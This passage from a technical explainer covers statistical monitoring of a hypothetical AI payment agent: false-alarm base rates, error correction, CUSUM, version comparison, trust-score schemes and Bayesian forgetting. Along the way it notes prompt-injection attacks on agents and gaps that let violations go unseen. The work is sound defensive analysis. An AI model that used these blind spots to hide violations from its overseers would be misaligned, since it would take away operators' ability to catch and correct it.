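Changing the monitor changes the number of flags. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compares two versions of a language model that judges recorded agent runs. The version given one step at a time catches 52.6% of violations and wrongly flags 38.2% of safe runs. The version given three steps catches 57.9% of violations and wrongly flags 47.1% of safe runs. An operator who switched from the first to the second would get nearly a quarter more false alarms on the same runs.

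A different mix of tasks can have a much larger effect. In the *SafetyDrift* runs, the share with a violation was 3% for debugging code and 80% for handling data. An agent that moved from nine debugging tasks in ten to an even split would see its overall rate rise from about 11% to 42%, without any change in how it handles either kind of task. To remove this effect, the assessor can calculate a separate rate for each kind of task and combine the rates using the mix in the certificate:

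adjusted rate = sum of (certified share of each kind × current rate for that kind)

In the earlier example of a takeover that brings in many handwritten invoices, the raw count rises from about 2 to 21 violations per 10,000 tasks, but the adjusted count stays at 2, which shows that the invoices caused the increase. The raw count still matters because the company loses more money.

The mix also affects false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector that flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are hard to tell from attacks. If a supplier starts writing "please follow the instructions below" on its invoices, the payment agent's monitor might flag many more runs even though the agent does nothing wrong.

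More thorough review also finds more violations. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently looked for defects in the same 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. The first reported 15 and the second 9. Most of their disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed, so replacing the second reviewer with the first could have made the agent seem to get much worse.

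To avoid mistaking the effect of a new monitor or new reviewers for a change in the agent, an operator can run the old and new monitors on the same batch of tasks and give new reviewers some tasks that others have already reviewed. If the new monitor flags 150 tasks in the batch and the old one flags 100, the difference comes from the monitor.

### Rare violations among false alarms

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the payment agent's violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean tasks. This is a good monitor by most standards, but it would hardly register the jump in cycle 3:

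| Expected number | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 2 | 20 |
| Violations the monitor flags | 1.6 | 16 |
| Clean tasks the monitor flags | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| All flags | 101.6 | 115.8 |

Violations increase tenfold, but flags increase by only 14%. The number of flags per cycle varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, and the difference between two cycles has a standard deviation of about 15, so an increase of 14 flags is within normal variation. Ramil and colleagues suggest setting alarm limits at a multiple of the standard deviation. A common choice is three standard deviations above the average. Using the cycle 2 average, that limit would be about 132 flags, and the cycle 3 count would exceed it only about 7% of the time.

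This is the base-rate problem. Cycle 2 has about 5,000 clean tasks for every violation, so even a small error rate on clean tasks produces far more flags than the violations do. One real detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* ranks attacked runs above clean ones 88% of the time. But when attacks make up 2% of runs, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one, at a setting meant to catch 80% of attacks. If attacks made up 0.1% of runs, only 1 alert in 250 would be true. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain a much larger share of misuse than real traffic does, so published test results tend not to show this problem.

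A stricter threshold would help. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean tasks and still caught 80% of violations, expected flags would rise from about 12 to 26. But *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that some monitors give many harmless runs the highest possible score, and no threshold can separate those runs from real misuse.

The operator can also have people check every flag. In cycle 3, reviewers would read 116 tasks instead of 10,000 and confirm about 16 violations, compared with 1 or 2 in cycle 2. Chance could not plausibly explain that increase. For rare violations, confirmed flags are therefore a much better signal than raw flags.

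This depends on a monitor that catches most violations. Zhang and colleagues studied a food-ordering agent whose automated judge passed all 100 conversations in one test batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The language model behind the judge had often detected the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, its notes described suspected bugs in 125. But its scoring form had no category for errors such as losing track of the customer's cart, so it recorded nearly all of these suspected bugs under "brand voice". The final pass-or-fail check did not use the scores, so the measured anomaly rate could be zero even when the model had detected defects.

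### Correcting the flag rate for the monitor's errors

If the monitor's error rates are known, one can work backwards from the flag rate. The monitor flags a share of violations, its sensitivity, and a share of clean tasks, its false-positive rate:

flag rate = violation rate × sensitivity + (1 − violation rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the violation rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

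violation rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In cycle 3 this becomes (0.01158 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.002, or 20 violations per 10,000 tasks. The result is exactly right because the example uses the expected number of flags and the true error rates, which an assessor would not know.

Errors in the false-positive rate affect the estimate most. If the true rate is 1% but the assessor assumes 1.1%, the estimate falls from 20 violations to 7, which is within the certified limit. If the assessor assumes 0.9%, it rises to 33. A similar relative error in sensitivity changes the estimate much less: assuming 70% instead of 80% raises it from 20 to 23.

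To measure the error rates, people have to label a calibration set, a sample of tasks that the monitor has also judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty that includes the size of this set. Applied to cycle 3 without their small-sample adjustments, and with 50 labelled violations, it gives these approximate 95% margins around the estimate of 20:

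| Clean tasks that people labelled | Margin, in violations per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±82 |
| 10,000 | ±36 |
| 100,000 | ±28 |

The margin never falls below about ±27, however many tasks people label, because the number of flags varies by chance. The correction therefore cannot distinguish the agent in cycle 3 from one that meets its limit of 10. It would do even worse in cycle 2, where about four times in ten the flag rate would fall below the false-positive rate and the formula would give a negative number of violations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero, which is sensible, but an estimate of zero obtained this way is not evidence that the agent committed no violations.

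*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the error by restricting the monitor's error rates to plausible ranges estimated from the labelled data. The best version of the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%, mostly where human labels were scarce. This helps with common failures, but a 30% reduction in mean squared error would shrink a typical error by only about a sixth.

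Even a well-measured error rate can go out of date. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid on new tasks as long as the monitor's errors depend only on whether the answer is right or wrong. Fiedler (2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*) tested this assumption on two small models that answered the same biology questions. He scored each judge by its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge scored 0.18 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. When he used a single calibration for both models, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The assumption also fails for the detector that flagged 11.8% of some harmless runs and 38.7% of others.

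Relying on old calibration after a model update is therefore risky. If the new model writes longer explanations and the monitor's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.14%, that alone adds 14 flags, as many as the extra violations in cycle 3. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's quality separately for each model. The payment agent's monitor scores 0.79 on his measure, well above any value in his biology test, but a high score is not enough when violations are this rare.

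Dividing the number of confirmed flags by the monitor's sensitivity estimates the number of violations without using the false-positive rate. In cycle 3, 16 ÷ 0.80 gives 20 violations. Sensitivity is hard to measure because it requires known violations. If the monitor caught 16 of the 20 violations that a full review found, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 58% and 92%, which would put the estimate between 17 and 27. That range is still enough to conclude that the agent exceeded its limit, if we ignore chance variation in the 16 confirmed flags.

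### What a random sample can miss

The operator might do without a monitor and have people review a random sample. At a violation rate of 0.2%, the chance that 500 tasks contain no violation is

(1 − 0.002)^500 ≈ 37%

So reviewers would find no violations in more than one cycle in three, even if the agent broke its rules twice as often as its certificate allows. Finding a violation would not prove much either, because an agent at the acceptable rate of cycles 1 and 2 would show at least one in about 10% of samples of 500.

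Randomly sampling the tasks the monitor did not flag is a weak way to check for violations it missed. In cycle 3, about 4 violations would remain among nearly 9,900 unflagged tasks, and a sample of 500 would contain none of them about 82% of the time.

Sampling where violations are likely is more efficient. Suppose again that 20% of invoices are handwritten and the agent wrongly pays 1 in 100 of those. If reviewers take all 500 tasks from the 2,000 handwritten invoices, the chance of finding no violations falls below 1%. They then multiply the number they find by four to estimate the total, because they checked a quarter of the handwritten invoices. They need a separate sample of typed invoices, because the handwritten sample won't reveal a new fault in how the agent handles typed ones.

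Reviewers miss some violations, and a second review helps estimate how many. Suppose one reviewer finds 16 violations, another finds 15 in the same tasks, and 12 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 16, or 75%, so the 15 are probably about 75% of the total. That suggests 20 violations, one more than the 19 they found together. The method underestimates the total if some violations are so well hidden that both reviewers tend to miss them.

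### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

Even with perfect counts, the assessor has to decide when an increase is too large to attribute to chance. In an ordinary significance test, they calculate the probability that an agent at the certified limit would commit at least as many violations as they observed, and raise an alarm if it is below 5%. The risk of a false alarm is 5% if they fix the number of tasks in advance and test once.

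An assessor who tests each week's tasks separately runs 13 tests per quarter. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%. Testing all the data so far every week gives somewhat fewer false alarms because successive tests share most of their data. Still, for normally distributed measurements, ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level give a false alarm about 19% of the time, and someone who never stops testing will eventually get one. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when the data determine when to stop, which is normal for a system that runs continuously.

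It is better to use a test that allows a check after every task. With only quarterly checks, a dangerous agent might run for three months before anyone acted.

### A running test of 0.1% against 0.2%

Such a test compares two possible violation rates: 0.1%, the certified limit, and 0.2%, the rate in cycle 3. The assessor starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it after each task by how much likelier the outcome is at 0.2% than at 0.1%:

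violation: 0.002 ÷ 0.001 = 2

clean task: 0.998 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.999

A violation doubles the ratio, and about 692 clean tasks halve it again. The assessor raises an alarm when it reaches 20.

Statisticians often explain the method as a bet, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) does. A gambler starts with €1 and bets that the agent violates its rules more often than the limit allows. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is 1:

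0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998 ÷ 0.999) = 1

In a fair game, no rule for when to stop can raise the gambler's expected wealth above €1. If the chance of ever reaching €20 were more than 1 in 20, stopping at €20 would raise it above €1. The risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often the assessor checks, and it is even lower if the agent's true rate is below 0.1%. Methods with this property are called anytime-valid. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the general rule that the assessor should raise the alarm when the gambler's wealth in euros reaches 1 divided by the acceptable risk.

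The time to a correct alarm follows from the average growth of the ratio's logarithm. At a true rate of 0.2%, this is

0.002 × ln(2) + 0.998 × ln(0.998 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 0.000387 per task

The logarithm of the ratio must reach ln(20) ≈ 3.0, which takes about 3.0 ÷ 0.000387 ≈ 7,700 tasks on average. The exact average is closer to 8,400, because the last violation usually carries the ratio past 20. The assessor would typically need most of a quarter to confirm a violation rate of twice the limit.

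These figures assume that reviewers check every task. If they check only the monitor's flags, the test compares confirmed violations at 0.08% and 0.16%, and the same approximation gives about 9,700 tasks. If nobody checks the flags, it gives about 105,000, which is more than two and a half years of tasks. So checking about 100 flags per quarter is a very good use of reviewers' time.

A serious weakness of the test is that it reacts slowly when an agent gets worse after a good start. By the end of cycle 2, with 4 violations in 20,000 tasks, the ratio has fallen to about 0.00000003. If the violation rate then rises to 0.2%, the ratio has to climb back to 1 and then to 20 before the test raises an alarm. That takes more than 50,000 tasks, or over five quarters.

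### CUSUM and other ways to detect a change

The test answers whether the rate has been too high since the start, whereas the assessor wants to know whether it has recently become too high. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution for industrial inspection, now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". The assessor keeps the logarithm of the ratio as a score but never lets it fall below zero:

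new score = max(0, old score + ln(multiplier))

The alarm still sounds at ln(20) ≈ 3.0. After two good cycles, the score is almost certainly at or near zero instead of far below it. If the 20 violations in cycle 3 are evenly spaced, CUSUM raises an alarm at the 13th, after 6,500 tasks. The average waiting time depends heavily on the true rate:

| True violation rate | Average number of tasks before an alarm |
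|---|---|
| 0.1% (the limit) | about 69,000 |
| 0.12% | about 30,000 |
| 0.2% | about 5,900 |

At the rate of cycles 1 and 2, CUSUM would almost never raise an alarm. If the rate rose to 0.12%, the agent would exceed its limit by a fifth, but it would usually run for months before the alarm. This is because the score falls on average at any true rate below about 0.144%, so only an unlucky run of violations can trigger the alarm. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when an agent should stop relying on a remembered shortcut, cites proofs that CUSUM is optimal. Those proofs concern a known change, such as one from 0.1% to exactly 0.2%. An assessor who wants to catch smaller increases has to design the score for them and accept longer waits or more false alarms.

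CUSUM also loses the 5% guarantee. Every return to zero is a new start, and with enough starts a false alarm is certain. One can control only the average time until it happens. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses a general bound for methods of this kind, under which an alarm threshold of 20 guarantees an average of at least 20 observations before a false alarm. For the payment agent, that would be a few hours, too short for the guarantee to be useful. Guaranteeing an average of a year, or 40,000 tasks, would require a threshold of 40,000, and CUSUM would then need about 25,000 tasks to detect a rate of 0.2%. The payment agent's figure of 69,000 comes from a direct calculation, which is possible because both rates are known.

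The bound is more useful when nobody can describe normal behaviour in a formula. Zhou and colleagues monitor text and images, including data from a clinical AI scribe, software that writes notes on medical visits. Their monitor compares each new item with a calibration set from before any change, and repeatedly updates its estimate of what has changed. In one version, a language model proposes descriptions of the differences in words. In their experiments, false alarms were under control with only 30 calibration items, and monitors that updated their estimates found changes faster than fixed ones. For the payment agent, nobody would have to decide in advance whether to watch for handwritten invoices or late-night payments. The alarm would also go off for harmless changes, such as a new supplier who writes in Spanish, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but does not show that the violation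 rate has risen.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that operators of deployed language models should adopt such methods generally, much as factories do for quality control. Xie adds that old calibration may no longer be valid after a change, which agrees with Fiedler's results on judges.

Early uses on AI systems show real but uneven benefits. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single answer to find where a model starts making things up. In the cases it caught, CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) to detect the change, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same rate of false alarms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements scarce human labels with labels from a language model. In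 its simulation, the alarm came about 220 steps after the model's error rate passed the permitted level, compared with 250 steps using human labels alone.

Thresholds do not transfer well from one model to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set its detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. CUSUM detected the drift in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler rule detected drift in more conversations but raised alarms in several without drift. Operators who change their agent's model would have to set the thresholds again, unless they count confirmed violations against a fixed limit. The payment agent's CUSUM does that, so its threshold doesn't depend on the model.

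Thresholds that adjust themselves carry a different risk, because they can adapt to a lasting deterioration. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) changes the threshold after every step so that alarms occur in a chosen share of steps. As printed, its formula raises the threshold whenever there is no alarm, so the threshold would keep rising until alarms stopped. Reversing the sign of the adjustment would fix this, but a lasting deterioration would then push the threshold up until alarms were as rare as before.

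### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

CUSUM needs thousands of live tasks to raise an alarm, and by then the agent may have made a dozen wrong payments. If the operator knows a new version is coming, it can compare that version directly with the old one by running both on the same tasks with the same monitor. Any difference between them then can't be due to a change in the mix of invoices or in the detector.

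Abbas and colleagues propose a simple statistic for this. For each task, someone records the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the task to a person or authorising an action. The statistic is the share of tasks on which consecutive versions t and t + 1 produce different outcomes:

D(t, t + 1) = tasks with different outcomes ÷ all tasks

They recommend two sets of tasks, a permanent one that every version must repeat and a fresh one that reflects new conditions.

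Suppose the old and new models of the payment agent differ on 90 of the 3,000 certification tasks, so D is 3%. In 60 of these, the new model asks a person where the old one paid, which is slower but probably safe. In the other 30, it pays where the old one asked. Reviewers can read those 30 in an afternoon, and any unauthorised payments among them are reasons not to adopt the update. D would still be 3% if the numbers were reversed, so the assessor should report each kind of change separately.

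Some of the 90 differences may be due to chance. Running the old model twice, as in Kaplan's null test, shows how many to expect. If the two runs differ on 60 tasks, a D of 3% is much less alarming than it looks.

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that D misses changes within an outcome type. If the old model paid the right account and the new one pays a fraudster's, both outcomes are "pay" and D does not change. The operator can reduce this problem by including the recipient and the amount in the outcome. D would still miss violations that both versions commit, so Abbas and colleagues want a separate check of whether each outcome is correct.

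That check can work with small numbers because the tasks are paired. For example, the new model might commit 6 violations on tasks that the old one handled correctly, while the old one commits none that the new one avoids. If the two were equally reliable, the chance that all 6 would come from the new model would be (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%. A repeat of the 3,000-task test should also produce about 6 violations at the cycle 3 rate.

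*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) combines version comparison with an anytime-valid test. The auditor sets a tolerance for differences too small to matter, then sends prompts until there is strong enough evidence of a larger difference. A few hundred prompts were enough to detect changes in a model's toxicity or translation quality. Toxicity is a matter of degree, so every answer provides some information about it, but when an agent breaks a rule only once in 500 tasks, most tasks provide very little information about how often it does so.

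## Updating the safety score from cycle to cycle

At the end of cycle 3, the payment agent's assessor has a clean certification test and three quarters of live results, and needs a scoring rule to combine them into one number. One reasonable rule puts the agent well within its limit of 1 violation per 1,000 tasks, while another puts it above the limit. Most published rules serve a different purpose, such as deciding which tools an agent may use at a given moment, so the assessor can't borrow one without adapting it.

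### Penalties that fade with time

A simple approach is to start at 100 and subtract points for bad behaviour. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, use it to score tools in telecom networks, where one company's agent may depend on another company's tool:

score = max(0, 100 − sum of weight × penalty)

There are five penalties, each between 0 and 100, and their weights add up to 1. They cover departures from approved settings, access outside the tool's scope, falls in network performance, inconsistent recommendations, and anomalies. Each anomaly counts for less as it ages:

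anomaly penalty = min(100, sum of 100 × e^(−age ÷ T))

The operator chooses T, the time after which 37% of an anomaly's penalty is left. In the paper's example, a tool that recommends antenna settings receives a faulty model update:

| Event | Points lost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations depart from the approved settings | 0.30 × 60 = 18 | 82 |
| Network performance falls | 0.25 × 40 = 10 | 72 |
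| A monitor reports an anomaly | 0.20 × 15 = 3 | 69 |

At 69 the tool is below 70, the level at which closer monitoring begins.

The last row doesn't follow from the formula. A new anomaly has an age of zero, so its penalty is 100, which lowers the score by 20 points to 52. A penalty of 15 would fit an anomaly 1.9 T old, but by then the score would have dropped to 52 and partly recovered. The tool gets closer monitoring either way, but a score of 52 is only just above 50, below which the tool could lose the right to change settings.

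A more serious problem is that the formula does not deduct more points for repeated violations. One new anomaly already lowers the score by the maximum of 20 points, so 20 simultaneous anomalies lower it by the same amount. The penalty for 20 anomalies only lasts longer, staying at its maximum for 3 T before it starts to fall. If the payment agent's unauthorised payments counted only as anomalies, its score could never drop below 80, however many it made.

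This happens because the weights add up to 1, which makes the score a weighted average. The largest default weight is 0.3, so one kind of evidence can remove at most 30 points. A tool with the worst possible result on one measure and perfect results on the other four would score at least 70, which isn't low enough to trigger monitoring.

When a single action causes two penalties within 60 seconds, such as one for a bad setting and another for the resulting fall in performance, only the larger one counts. This feature is worth copying because without it, a single fault could look like several.

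Sharma and colleagues tested the system in a simulated network of 30 tools. The main simulation subtracted random penalties of 10 to 30 points instead of calculating them from the formula. It therefore measured how quickly a lower score would reach other companies, but provides no evidence that a low score identifies an unsafe tool.

### Quick loss and slow recovery

People often lose trust in someone quickly and regain it slowly. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply this pattern to an agent's permissions. AgentCap is software that sits between an agent and its tools and decides whether each call may go ahead. It doesn't issue or withdraw certificates. Its trust score t lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.8 and changes after every outcome:

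after an anomaly: new t = t × (1 − 0.3)

after a normal outcome: new t = t + 0.01 × (1 − t)

Three anomalies in a row reduce the score from 0.8 to 0.560, 0.392 and 0.274. After the second, the agent may no longer change anything, and after the third AgentCap withdraws all its permissions and isolates it. Recovery is much slower. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap to full trust, so climbing from 0.392 back to 0.8 takes n outcomes, where

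0.608 × 0.99^n = 0.2

This gives n ≈ 111.

Rules like this are good at stopping an attack in progress, when several suspicious calls come close together. They are poor at measuring a rare violation. In cycle 3, the payment agent committed a violation about once every 500 tasks, and after 500 clean tasks less than 1% of the lost trust is still missing. In the long run, the average score settles where losses and gains balance:

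average t = 0.01 × (1 − q) ÷ (0.01 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q)

Here q is the share of outcomes that count as anomalies. If only confirmed violations count, the average is 0.99 at cycle 2's rate and 0.94 at cycle 3's, so an agent at twice its certified limit would look excellent. If every flag from a monitor with 1% false alarms counts, the averages are 0.76 and 0.74, and false alarms determine almost the whole score.

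A single false alarm can also lead to repeated score cuts, because AgentCap treats a refused call as an anomaly. In a sample banking policy, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money. Suppose a false alarm lowers the payment agent's score from 0.8 to 0.56. When the agent next tries to pay an invoice, AgentCap refuses, and the refusal lowers the score to 0.392. If the agent tries once more, it ends up isolated without having done anything wrong.

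Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings of the starting score, the two rates and the thresholds. Depending on the setting, the agent lost all its permissions after 1 to 10 anomalies, and the legitimate request in every trial went through. The settings therefore control how fast the system reacts, which also follows from the formulas. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that agents read, AgentCap reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent running GPT-5.4 from 33% to 0%. That result covers the whole permission system, including its checks on where a payment's recipient came from, so it doesn't show how much the trust score contributed.

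### Weighted composites with a cap

Another approach scores aspects of an agent's work separately and combines the scores. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model and some fixed checks to give ten scores from 0 to 100, based on a record of everything the agent did during a task. The composite score is their weighted average. Preserving the user's instruction and getting correct results from tools each have a weight of 0.15. Planning, choosing tools, calling them correctly and sound safety reasoning each have 0.10. Memory, faithfulness to tool results and security each have 0.08, and keeping to the expected course of action has 0.06.

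With these weights, an agent that scores zero on security and 100 on everything else would get 92. AgentAudit prevents this by capping the composite at 30 if security, faithfulness or keeping to the expected course scores 29.9 or less. This is a sensible correction, but with perfect scores elsewhere, a drop in security from 30 to 29 cuts the composite from 94 to 30. The cap also leaves out some serious failures. When an attacker's instruction takes over, the score for preserving the user's instruction falls towards zero, but if nothing else went wrong, the composite would still be 85.

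The validation ran five models once on each of nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average score, 95.1, and GPT-5 was second with 80.6, but Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all 45 runs, including its own. A separate label describes how the model behaved, and it sometimes contradicts the score. In an email task with a hidden malicious instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 although it was labeled as having understood the instruction and carried it out. GPT-5 scored 30 on the same task and was labeled as having avoided the attack only because it failed to understand the task. Either some of the labels are wrong or the composite score doesn't reflect a successful attack. An assessor would have to find out which before relying on the labels or the scores.

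KYA, the open-source system whose hash-chained logs came up earlier, scores risk, so a higher number is worse. Quadri starts with a static score based on what the agent could do. For example, an agent gets 30 points if it works without human oversight and 4 for every tool that can change data. Dangerous combinations multiply the total, such as running code while accepting input from users. KYA then adds up to 50 points for misbehaviour in the past 24 hours:

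runtime points = min(50, sum of weight × log₂(1 + number of events))

The total cannot exceed 100. Because of the logarithm, 20 events of one kind add only 4.4 times as many points as a single event. Quadri wants variety to matter more than repetition, so that one attempt to use a forbidden tool plus one data leak counts as worse than ten attempts to use forbidden tools. With equal weights, the formula does the opposite, giving 2 for the first case and about 3.5 for the second. The intended order requires a leak to weigh about 2.5 times as much as a forbidden tool call.

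The 24-hour window makes this score unsuitable for a quarterly decision. With 20 violations spread randomly over cycle 3, the payment agent would have runtime points only about 20% of the time, compared with 2% in cycle 2. Someone checking the score on a random day would probably see no difference between the two cycles.

KYA's tests show that the software works on four databases and blocked or flagged 89% of 1,200 attack attempts. They don't show that agents with high scores cause more incidents, and Quadri describes the weights as heuristic. The paper's worked example raises doubts about how consistently people can apply the weights. It scores a loan-review agent at 77 twice, once with no human oversight (30 points) and once with partial oversight (10 points). Both calculations use a multiplier of 1.25, so the difference in oversight alone should change the score by 25 points.

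### Bayesian updating of a violation rate

The payment agent's certificate makes a claim about a single rate, so the assessor can estimate that rate directly. Bayesian updating starts with a prior, a probability for each possible rate before any evidence, and adjusts it as results arrive. A uniform prior treats all rates between 0% and 100% as equally likely. After v violations in n tasks, the average of the updated probabilities is

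estimated rate = (v + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The uniform prior is very pessimistic, since its average violation rate is 50%. But it counts only as much as two tasks, one of them a violation, so 3,000 clean test tasks lower the estimate to 0.033%.

The simplest way to update the score is to pool all the evidence, so that a task from the certification test counts as much as one from yesterday. After cycle 3, the agent has 24 violations in 33,000 tasks, and the estimate is 25 ÷ 33,002, or 0.076%. That is below the certified limit of 0.1%, even though the agent committed violations at twice that limit throughout the latest quarter.

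A forgetting factor gives old evidence less weight. It is a number between 0 and 1 by which the assessor multiplies all earlier counts, including the prior, before adding new ones. With a factor of 0.5 per cycle, the calculation for the payment agent goes like this:

| After | Violations, pooled | Tasks, pooled | Estimate | Violations, factor 0.5 | Tasks, factor 0.5 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
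| Certification test | 1 | 3,002 | 0.033% | 1 | 3,002 | 0.033% |
| Cycle 1 | 3 | 13,002 | 0.023% | 2.5 | 11,501 | 0.022% |
| Cycle 2 | 5 | 23,002 | 0.022% | 3.25 | 15,750.5 | 0.021% |
| Cycle 3 | 25 | 33,002 | 0.076% | 21.625 | 17,875.25 | 0.121% |

The two methods give nearly the same results while the agent behaves consistently, but after cycle 3 they lead to opposite conclusions. In cycle 3 alone, the agent committed 20 violations in 10,000 tasks, a rate of 0.20%, which the uniform prior raises to 0.21%.

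A Bayesian calculation also gives a range for the rate and the probability that it is above the limit:

| Evidence | Estimate | 95% range | Probability that the rate exceeds 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence pooled | 0.076% | 0.05% to 0.11% | 6% |
| Factor of 0.5 | 0.121% | 0.08% to 0.18% | 78% |
| Cycle 3 only | 0.21% | 0.13% to 0.31% | over 99% |

The 6% is misleadingly reassuring because pooling assumes that the agent had the same violation rate all along. If the model update changed that rate, 23,000 of the 33,000 tasks reflect the old model's rate rather than the current one's.

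A longer record of good behaviour hides new bad behaviour for longer. Suppose the agent had completed ten good cycles instead of two before the update, with 2 violations in each. The pooled estimate would then take nine bad cycles, more than two years, to rise above 0.1%. In that time the agent would commit 180 violations, twice as many as its certificate allows.

### How much to forget

Heavier forgetting makes the score react faster but also makes it noisier. With a factor f, the score in the long run uses the equivalent of 10,000 ÷ (1 − f) tasks. The table below compares four factors for an agent with a long history. The third column assumes that violations rise from 2 to 20 per cycle. The last column is for a different agent, which averages 8 violations per cycle and is therefore within its limit.

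| Factor | Tasks behind the score | Cycles until the estimate passes 0.1% | How often the acceptable agent appears to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (latest cycle only) | 10,000 | 1 | 18% of cycles |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 1 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 50,000 | 3 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 6 | 0.2% |

With a factor of 0.5, the score responds as fast as one based only on the latest cycle and produces fewer false alarms, but the acceptable agent would still appear to break its limit about once every nine cycles. With a factor of 0.9, false alarms almost never occur, but the dangerous agent's score stays within the limit for more than a year.

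A single fixed factor is a compromise that allows for changes nobody noticed. When the assessor knows that the operator has replaced the model, a factor of 0 is better for evidence that depends on the model. This is close to what Srivastava requires when a major change invalidates evidence. Results from the new model's pre-release test can then replace the old record. While the configuration stays the same, a factor of 0.8 or 0.9 discards little evidence. Formulas that reduce a certificate's value every day use only its age, so they cannot distinguish a replaced model from an unchanged configuration.

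### Missing records and idle agents

In cycle 4, reviewers found 1 violation in the 9,000 tasks with complete logs. If the assessor applies the factor of 0.5 and ignores the other 1,000 tasks, the estimate falls from 0.121% to 0.066%, back within the limit.

A wider range would be more honest. If none of the missing tasks contained a violation, the estimate would be 0.062%, and if all of them did, it would be 5.3%. The assessor can narrow the range with outside records. In the earlier example, the bank's list and the approval system showed that the 1,000 missing tasks contained at most 5 unauthorised payments, which puts the estimate between 0.062% and 0.089%. Both figures are below the limit, so the missing logs no longer matter for this claim, although some uncertainty from chance remains.

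Where no such records exist, the assessor can cap the score. In one simple version, a cycle whose records are less than 99% complete can make the score worse but never better. The payment agent would stay at 0.121% until its operator recovered enough of the missing records. The drawback is that a well-behaved operator that lost records to a broken disk also has to wait for its better score.

The assessor can also withhold the score when the range is too wide to be useful, as with 0.062% to 5.3%. This is clearer than publishing a number that nobody should rely on. Withholding the score works only if a missing score has consequences, because otherwise an operator with bad results would prefer no score. Software that reads the score also must not fall back on the last good value.

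Averaging completeness into the score is a mistake. Suppose an agent gets 100 points for conduct if it commits no violations and 0 if it reaches its limit, and that conduct and completeness each count for half:

| Cycle | Conduct | Completeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 89 | 90 | 89 |

In cycle 3, the agent gets 50 points for perfect logs even though it breaks its rules at twice the permitted rate. An operator that hides enough violations gains far more points for conduct than it loses for completeness. Good records make the evidence about an agent more reliable without making its payments safer.

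Composite scores can also hide missing evidence. According to Nag and colleagues, AgentAudit cannot assess planning, memory or tool calls when an agent's provider exposes too little of what the agent did. These three have a combined weight of 0.28. If an assessor dropped them and rescaled the rest, the score would still be between 0 and 100, so a buyer couldn't tell that more than a quarter of the assessment was missing.

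An idle agent produces no evidence, so its score should become less certain without getting better or worse. Few of these rules work that way. In the telecom system, the anomaly penalty fades even if nobody uses the tool, so an unused tool can regain its points. KYA's runtime points disappear after a day. In AgentCap, by contrast, only outcomes change the score, so an idle agent stays at 0.392 indefinitely, and an agent at 0.99 keeps that score even if attackers develop new methods in the meantime.

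The Bayesian estimate with a forgetting factor comes closest. If the payment agent had been idle in the quarter after cycle 3, both of its counts would have halved. The estimate would have stayed at 0.121%, but the 95% range would have widened from 0.08%–0.18% to 0.06%–0.20%.

### Severity and agents that optimise for the score

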